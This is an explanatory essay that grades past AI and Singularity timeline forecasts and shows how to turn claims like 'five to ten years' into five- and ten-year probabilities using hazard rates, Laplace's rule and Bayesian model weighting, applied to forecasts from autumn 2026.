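This team gave itself a low mark of 65% and published its calculations, whereas forecasters who grade themselves are often generous, as Kurzweil was. The 65% is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew roughly as expected. The team also found an error in a graph it had published. Progress in the length of programming task that AI can complete was 66% as fast as the graph showed, but 104% as fast as the team's model actually implied.

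If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. Because the horizon was so short, progress can be a third slower than forecast and the dates will still be only a year or two too early. At the same pace, something forecast for ten years ahead would take about fifteen.

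That assessment has since changed. By September 2026 Anthropic's annual revenue rate was around $65 billion, compared with $38 billion for the largest company in the story. Todd puts the overall pace by then at 70 to 90% of the story's. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that one important part of the story was running five months early. They relied on an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. From this they calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

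METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and its estimate covers one company, so "five months ahead" is much less certain than a benchmark score. AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. By April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Specialists who follow the evidence full time can change a date by a year or more within a few months, so a one-year difference between two forecasts is not meaningful.

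Other short-range forecasts from 2025 were similarly mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a public survey in which respondents expected a score of 88% on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark by the end of the year. The result was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading companies by a factor of about two.

### Too early about transformations

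Forecasts of a near Singularity made in the 1990s and 2000s all failed, and recent forecasts of sweeping change have often failed too. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Elon Musk expected in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, but this did not happen. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027", so his forecast has one more year to run.

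Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made one of the few famous forecasts with a horizon of exactly five years. In 2016 he advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. It had settled five prominent forecasts by September 2026, and the only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The other three misses were Musk's forecast, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five forecasts chosen for their prominence are a small and unrepresentative sample, but the one success was about a specific ability, and the failures were mostly about jobs or general intelligence.

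Some of those misses now look small. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, about a year after Amodei's deadline. Todd found that company leaders were the only group who had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. He thinks readers would have done well to assume that whatever a leader promised in six months would take six to eighteen months. He based this rule on a year and a half of forecasts, and it may not hold for longer ones. Applied to a ten-year forecast, it would give a range of ten to thirty years.

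Forecasters who underestimated what AI would be able to do were often right about the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has not been one. AI companies have earned much more revenue than nearly everyone predicted, but customers can spend $100 billion a year on AI without greatly changing the work done across a whole country.

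A forecaster can make both mistakes at once. Suppose a transformation needs five separate advances, each with an 80% chance of arriving within ten years. A forecaster who gives each one 60% is too pessimistic about all of them. If the advances are independent, the chance of getting all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the same forecaster is too optimistic if they give the transformation a 50% chance because it makes a convincing story. In reality the advances would help one another, so the true figure would be above 33%, but it could not be above 80%, the chance of any single advance.

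### Whether benchmark results bear on the Singularity

People who predict each step too late will probably predict the final outcome too late as well, unless they have corrected for this elsewhere in their forecast. In mathematics, benchmarks were also a better guide than Todd had assumed. He had expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights, but AI passed 90% on FrontierMath and solved famous open problems within the same few months.

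Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, though, because a system can practise with a program that checks its proofs. The office work at which the best models still fail has no such checker. Success in mathematics should raise a reader's probability of human-level AI within ten years, but the size of the increase depends on how much of the remaining work resembles mathematics, which the forecasting record can't show.

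It is also unclear whose long-range views to trust. The organisers of the 2022 tournament had hoped that people who did well on short-range questions would share a view of the long-range risks, but the correlations between accuracy so far and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. A forecaster who was right about the Olympiad has therefore earned some trust on similar questions, but not much on what superintelligence would do to the world.

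### The missing ten-year record

Very few ten-year AI forecasts that included a probability have reached their target date. AI Impacts lists three small surveys that come close. Twenty-one people at a 2009 conference on AGI gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2020, 72 people at the 2012 conference gave it 10% by 2022, and 37 experts whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 gave it 10% by 2025. Human-level AI did not arrive by any of these dates, as all three groups had thought most likely.

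Those results provide almost no evidence about calibration. They amount to one observation, because if human-level AI had not arrived by 2025, it had not arrived by 2020 or 2022 either. Someone who thought the chance of arrival was 10% gave this outcome a 90% probability, and someone who thought it was 30% gave it 70%, so the evidence favours the first person by a ratio of only 1.3 to 1. In the oldest survey on the list, from 1972, the median answer among 67 computer scientists was fifty years. That forecast of 2022 was too early, but it is also a single case.

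Better evidence is due in 2030, when the next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use them to compare accuracy over five to eight years with accuracy over shorter periods. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, their log scores (lower is better) will be 4.6 and 2.4, and if he doesn't, both will be under 0.1.

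The median member of the newer expert panel expects that by 2030 AI will use 7% of American electricity, assist in 18% of working hours and provide daily companionship for 15% of adults. The panel's organisers also asked members what share of their fellow panellists would, in 2030, choose each of several scenarios as the closest to reality. The average answer for "rapid" progress was 23%. The first version of the report presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, and the organisers corrected it after a critic objected, as a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* explains. The figure is an expected share of panellists, so even a member who was certain that progress would be moderate would answer 23% if they expected that share of colleagues to judge it rapid.

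## How to turn "very near" into probabilities for five and ten years

To compare a claim that the Singularity is "very near" with other forecasts, a reader needs the probability that it happens within five years and the probability that it happens within ten. Counting from December 2026, those periods end in December 2031 and December 2036. Forecasters rarely give both probabilities. They name a year or a range, and the reader has to work out which part of their beliefs it describes.

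### What "five to ten years" can mean

Someone who says that human-level AI is five to ten years away may mean that their median falls in that range. They may mean an 80% interval, with a 10% chance of an earlier arrival and a 10% chance of a later one. Or they may mean the earliest it could realistically happen.

| Meaning | Chance within five years | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 7½ years | 37% | 60% |
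| 80% interval | 10% | 90% |
| Best case (a 10% chance within 7½ years) | 7% | 13% |

The first and last rows assume that the chance is the same every year. The same phrase can mean anything from a 13% to a 90% chance within ten years. The quickest way to find out what a forecaster means is to ask how likely ten years are to pass without the event. The three answers would be 40%, 10% and 87%.

A year can also be a mode, the single most likely year. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, published his probabilities for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, though he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks almost everyone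 who heard "four years" would take it to mean three to five. He also thinks a clever policymaker who understood the whole forecast would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when it would happen.

News reports tend to pick the earliest date. In the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, experts say that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Anyone who sees even a 2% chance of it arriving next year could agree with that.

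### The chance per year

The simplest way to fill in the missing years is to assume a constant hazard rate *h*, the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. The chance of getting through *t* years without the event is then (1 − *h*)ᵗ. If a forecaster gives even odds within ten years, (1 − *h*)¹⁰ = 0.5, so *h* is 6.7%. The chance within five years is 1 − 0.933⁵, or 29%. This is more than half the ten-year chance because the event can happen in the second five years only if it didn't happen in the first five.

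| Median wait | Chance per year | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12.9% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 29% | 50% |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 16% | 29% |
| 40 years | 1.7% | 8% | 16% |

A constant rate implies a very wide range of dates. The date by which the event has a 90% chance of happening is about 22 times as far away as the date by which it has a 10% chance. If the chance is 10% within five years, it reaches 90% only after 109 years. For an 80% interval of five to ten years, the rate has to jump from about 2% a year to 36% a year after the fifth year. A forecaster might have a reason to expect that jump, such as a schedule for new data centres, but readers can ask what it is.

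Ord's own 80% interval for the arrival of AI that transforms the world runs from 3 to 100 years. That is even wider than a constant yearly chance allows, so the yearly chance implied by his interval must eventually fall. A falling chance makes sense for a technology that nobody fully understands. If AI has not transformed the world by 2070, the problem is probably harder than people thought, and the chance for 2071 should be lower than the chance for 2031.

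A reader with no opinion about how AI works can calculate a starting point from the number of years that have passed without success. Laplace's rule of succession treats each year as a trial with an unknown chance of success. After *n* failures, it gives a chance of *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1) that success will come in the next *k* years. AI has been a research field for about 70 years, so the rule gives 5/76, or 7%, for the next five years and 10/81, or 12%, for the next ten. Tom Davidson refined this kind of calculation, counting trials in three ways. His central estimate, described in Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors*, was an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036. Davidson deliberately left out nearly everything researchers know about AI, so his figure is a starting point that needs adjusting for recent progress.

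### When a date can keep receding

Repeating the same forecast every year isn't necessarily a mistake, though sceptics like to say that fusion power is always 25 years away. An atom of promethium-145, for example, has a half-life of 17.7 years, so the average wait for it to decay is about 25 years. If it hasn't decayed after 25 years, the average wait from then is still 25 years, because its chance of decaying in any given year doesn't change with age. The expected date therefore moves one year later with each year that passes. Under Laplace's rule it moves two years later with each year without success, because the median wait is one year longer than the time already spent.

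If a forecaster claims to know the schedule and then keeps postponing the date without changing the theory, that is evidence against the theory. Kurzweil makes this kind of claim, because he extrapolates dates from a curve. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2029 and he names a later year, he should explain which part of his calculation was wrong.

Forecasts with short horizons fail this way much faster than those with long ones. If someone had given even odds of the Singularity within twenty years, every year since the end of 1996, their forecasts would have implied a 35% chance that it still hadn't happened by now. For even odds within ten years the figure is 12.5%, and for even odds within two years it is about 1 in 33,000. Three decades without a Singularity are therefore weak evidence against the twenty-year model but overwhelming evidence against the two-year one.

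Unlike an atom, AI also changes visibly. A forecaster who reports rapid progress every year but never shortens the wait must have found the remaining work harder than expected, and should be able to say which work. When the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward in April 2026, it explained why. It had estimated that the length of programming task AI could complete was doubling every 5.5 months. After new models kept to a faster trend, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time to 4 months.

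Forecasters who keep a fixed date also have to change either their probability or their assumed chance per year. Someone who today gives even odds of the Singularity by 2036, assuming a constant chance per year, should give only 29% if it hasn't happened by the end of 2031. If they still say 50%, they have nearly doubled the chance per year and need evidence for the increase.

### An update with two models

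A reader who is unsure which model is right can combine several and adjust their weights as evidence comes in. Suppose Model A, based on Vinge's window, spreads 95% of the probability evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030 and puts the other 5% later. Model B gives the Singularity a 1% chance each year from 2005. The reader gives the two models equal weight at first and sees no Singularity by the end of 2026.

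1. Under Model A, the chance of getting this far without a Singularity was 5% plus four twenty-sixths of 95%, or 19.6%. Under Model B it was 0.99²², or 80.2%.
2. The weight on Model A therefore drops from 50% to 19.6/(19.6 + 80.2), or 20%.
3. If Model A is right, 14.6 of the remaining 19.6 points fall in the next four years, so the chance of a Singularity by the end of 2030 is 75%. If Model B is right, it is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 4%.
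4. Weighting the two figures gives 18%.

Each year that passes without the Singularity makes Model A less credible, as a reader who also considers Model B will see. Someone who believes only Model A will instead think the Singularity more imminent each year, up to 2030.

So far the estimate uses only the fact that the Singularity has not happened. Recent AI progress is further evidence. It multiplies the odds on Model A by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that progress was under Model A than under Model B. The table's ten-year figures are based on the assumption that the last 5% of Model A's probability falls after 2036.

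| Likelihood ratio | Weight on Model A | By end of 2030 | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (progress ignored) | 20% | 18% | 19% | 22% |
| 3 | 42% | 34% | 34% | 37% |
| 10 | 71% | 54% | 54% | 56% |

The model puts almost no probability between 2031 and 2036, but only because Vinge's window ends in 2030. Anyone using this model seriously would want to smooth that cutoff.

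The calculation also depends on how the Singularity is defined. Scott Aaronson, who once expected human-level AI to take centuries or millennia, wrote in September 2026 that the Singularity "has already started" but is "wildly unevenly distributed". Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes Aaronson asking whether his self of twenty years ago, shown the news of those weeks, would have agreed that it looked like the beginning of an AI Singularity, and answering yes. On Aaronson's definition, the first step of the calculation is wrong because the event has occurred within Model A's window. The figures above apply to Vinge's definition, which is still unmet.

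### What justifies a ratio of three or ten

To choose a ratio, the reader has to estimate how likely the progress was under each model, given that there has been no Singularity yet. Under Model A, the Singularity is probably less than four years away, so suppose there is a 60% chance that AI would be proving famous conjectures by now. Under Model B, the average wait is a century. If machines can do such mathematics only shortly before they surpass people at everything, the chance of seeing it already might be 6%, which makes the ratio 10. If mathematics is more like chess, which computers mastered decades before most other work, the chance might be 20%, which makes the ratio 3.

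The disagreement is therefore about how closely success in mathematics is tied to general ability. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues for a close tie in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He points out that AI is best at well-defined problems with answers that a machine can check, and that much of AI research consists of such problems. A laboratory can measure whether a new training method works without a theory of why. If AI automates that research, its other weaknesses could disappear soon afterwards.

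One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, replied that the hard part is defining a measure that a system can't game, and that turning vague goals into such measures is most of the work of building human-level AI. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good general measures already exist, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. He also concedes that AI is currently worse than people at almost everything, and that a system able to solve a Millennium Prize Problem can't edit his videos. That concession supports a lower ratio, because we would expect such wide gaps if the Singularity were still far off.

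A surprising event favours the faster model only if that model gave it a higher probability than the slower model did. The AI Futures Project's own model gave the recent speed-up at Anthropic less than a 4% chance. If a slower model had given it 1%, the speed-up could favour the faster model by up to 4 to 1. If both had given it the same probability, the ratio would be 1 and the speed-up would favour neither.

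Disappointing results belong in the calculation too. With more data by July 2026, the AI Futures Project still put progress at only about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The best models also fail at ordinary office tasks. If a reader thinks these results are half as likely under Model A as under Model B, a ratio of 10 becomes 5.

Ratios can be multiplied only when the evidence behind them is independent. If a reader assigns a ratio of 3 each to the Riemann proof, the solution of the fluid-flow problem and the programming scores, multiplying them gives 27, and a 65% chance of a Singularity by the end of 2030. But all three probably reflect one improvement in how laboratories train models. If so, the combined ratio should be closer to 3, and the chance closer to 34%.

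The choice of models can matter more than the ratio. In a third model, Model C, AI improves quickly but the Singularity is equally likely in each of the thirty years from 2027 to 2056. If the three models start with equal weight, and recent progress is 10 times likelier under A or C than under B, the chance of a Singularity by the end of 2030 is 22%, compared with 54% in the two-model calculation. By the end of 2036 it is 38%. Rapid progress is good evidence against Model B, but it doesn't favor A over C. The two-model calculation gives a higher chance for 2030 because all the weight B loses goes to A.

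Readers who start with different opinions will also reach different probabilities. If both accept a ratio of 10, a reader who initially gave Model A a 10% chance arrives at 19% by the end of 2030, while one who began at even odds arrives at 54%. A ratio of 1,000 would bring them to 72% and 74%. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, describes science as a way of accumulating evidence this strong, so that people can agree whatever they believed beforehand. No published evidence about the date of the Singularity is nearly that strong, so reasonable people can see the same news and still disagree.

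### Forecasts from autumn 2026

Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, "but plausibly as early as next year". Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He gave no probability. If "expects" means at least even odds by the end of 2030, and the chance is the same each year, the probability is at least 58% by the end of 2031 and at least 82% by the end of 2036.

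His forecast has two steps. AI first matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and automated research then makes several years of progress in one. If the date depends on both steps, their probabilities have to multiply to at least 50%, so 70% for each would fall just short, at 49%.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the second step is possible but doubts the evidence for it. In a debate with Kokotajlo (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he questioned whether better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, could keep a feedback loop going for long. According to the published summary, he sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. In the conversation he said 10–20% over three years. His median for full automation is 2040.

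These two dates imply a falling hazard rate, if we assume that an explosion would lead to full automation almost at once. With 20% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2040, the chance per year is about 11% at first and 4% afterwards. That gives 29% by the end of 2031 and 42% by the end of 2036. Starting instead from 10% over the first three years gives 19% and 38%. The falling rate fits his reasoning that if the software loop works, it will work soon, and if it doesn't, progress will have to wait for chips and data. Someone who knew only his median of 2040 and assumed a constant rate would get 22% and 39%, and could easily miss the early risk.

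In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin attached no probability to his joke that superhuman AI is twenty years away. If the joke is taken at face value and twenty years is the median, the probability is 16% within five years and 29% within ten. His reposted article from late November is a better guide to his opinion. It compares a future in which superintelligent agents take over the economy with one in which AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves most other fields unchanged. Quiggin found the second "a bit more plausible" and added that nobody could tell for sure. That might mean a 40–45% chance of the first, with no date attached.

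*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey of its expert panel, taken before most of the year's mathematical results. The median date for human-level AI was 2050, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The panel used a demanding definition, under which AI has to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the cost of a person. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicted "AGI 2027" in October without defining it.

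| Forecast | Event | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | 58% | 82% |
| Erdil | Full automation | 19–29% | 38–42% |
| Ord | AI transforms the world | about 20% | about 43% |
| Expert panel | Human-level AI | 13% | 25% |
| Quiggin's joke, taken literally | Superhuman AI | 16% | 29% |

Ord's row comes from his 1 in 5 chance within five years and his median of 2038. Most of the other figures assume a constant rate, so they could easily be off by ten percentage points. Ord suggests that averaging the forecasts of a few experts who disagree is a reasonable approach. The first four rows average about 29% by the end of 2031 and just under 50% by the end of 2036. These rows don't all forecast the same event and aren't a representative sample, but their average is a more sensible starting point than any one of them.

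The nearest forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance, depending on the team member, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as giving a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. A reader who thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent this would reduce the 1 in 3 to 1 in 4.

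Kokotajlo's forecasts show how quickly such probabilities change. Early in 2026 he gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts by the end of the current presidential term, in January 2029. In the November debate he gave a chance of over 50% that an intelligence explosion, which would have much the same result, would happen before 2029.

By the end of 2028 readers will be able to compare Kokotajlo's forecast with Erdil's. If the explosion has happened, that will favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1 (50% against 20%), and if it hasn't, that will favour Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1 (80% against 50%). Neither result would settle whose model is better. Impressive advances before then won't count for Kokotajlo if Erdil expected them too. Erdil expects that by next year AI will beat any game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If it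 does, the ratio between their models will be close to 1, because both men will have expected it.

### The date to be ready by

People should usually be ready for an event before the date they expect it to happen. A town that expects its volcano to erupt in about thirty years still needs an evacuation plan this year. Ord similarly argues that a mayor who hears there is a 20% chance of an eruption next year can't carry on as if the volcano won't erupt, even though it probably won't.

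By a simple rule, preparation is worthwhile when the chance of needing it, multiplied by the loss it would prevent, exceeds its cost. If that loss is ten times the cost, the threshold is 10%, and the second date, the planning date, is the day when the total chance reaches 10%. For someone with a median of ten years and a constant rate, that day comes after about eighteen months, in mid-2028. If the preparations take three years, they should have begun in 2025.

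Forecasters who disagree widely about the expected date can have similar planning dates. The chance reaches 10% at the end of 2029 with a median of twenty years, and in the summer of 2030 with the expert panel's median of 2050. The medians are up to fourteen years apart, but the planning dates differ by only about two years. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether the chance before 2029 was 20% or over 50%, but they agreed that either figure was high enough to need a plan and that no adequate plan exists.

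This result also depends on the constant rate, which puts substantial probability in the first few years. If "five to ten years" is instead an 80% interval, the chance does not reach 10% until the end of 2031. For planning, it is therefore more important to ask a forecaster about the next two years than about the median.

People can prepare for an early arrival without betting on one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He rejects any plan that needs more time than that, and also any plan that has no fallback if such an AI does not arrive in 2027. Ord lists work that is useful only after several years, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he thinks there is a 4 in 5 chance that transformative AI will take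 longer than that, so he no longer considers it too late to write one.

Ord also suspects that people who work on AI risk may already be focusing too much on early arrival. A reply to his essay, *broad timelines*, accepts that the range of dates is wide but argues that most people should focus on the early ones. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Ord wants governments and universities to do more about an early arrival, and his advice to think longer-term is mainly for specialists who already do a lot.

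Confusing the two dates distorts forecasts as well as plans. Yudkowsky moved his date to 2008 partly because he had begun to ask when he would need to act. He kept the two dates separate in January 2001, when he advised Fehlinger, whose mortgage ran past 2008. He told Fehlinger not to count on escaping the payments, because the range still went up to 2020. But he thought Fehlinger could rely on a Singularity by 2025, because that was so far beyond the expected date. Anyone who had saved only enough to last until 2025 would now be short of money.
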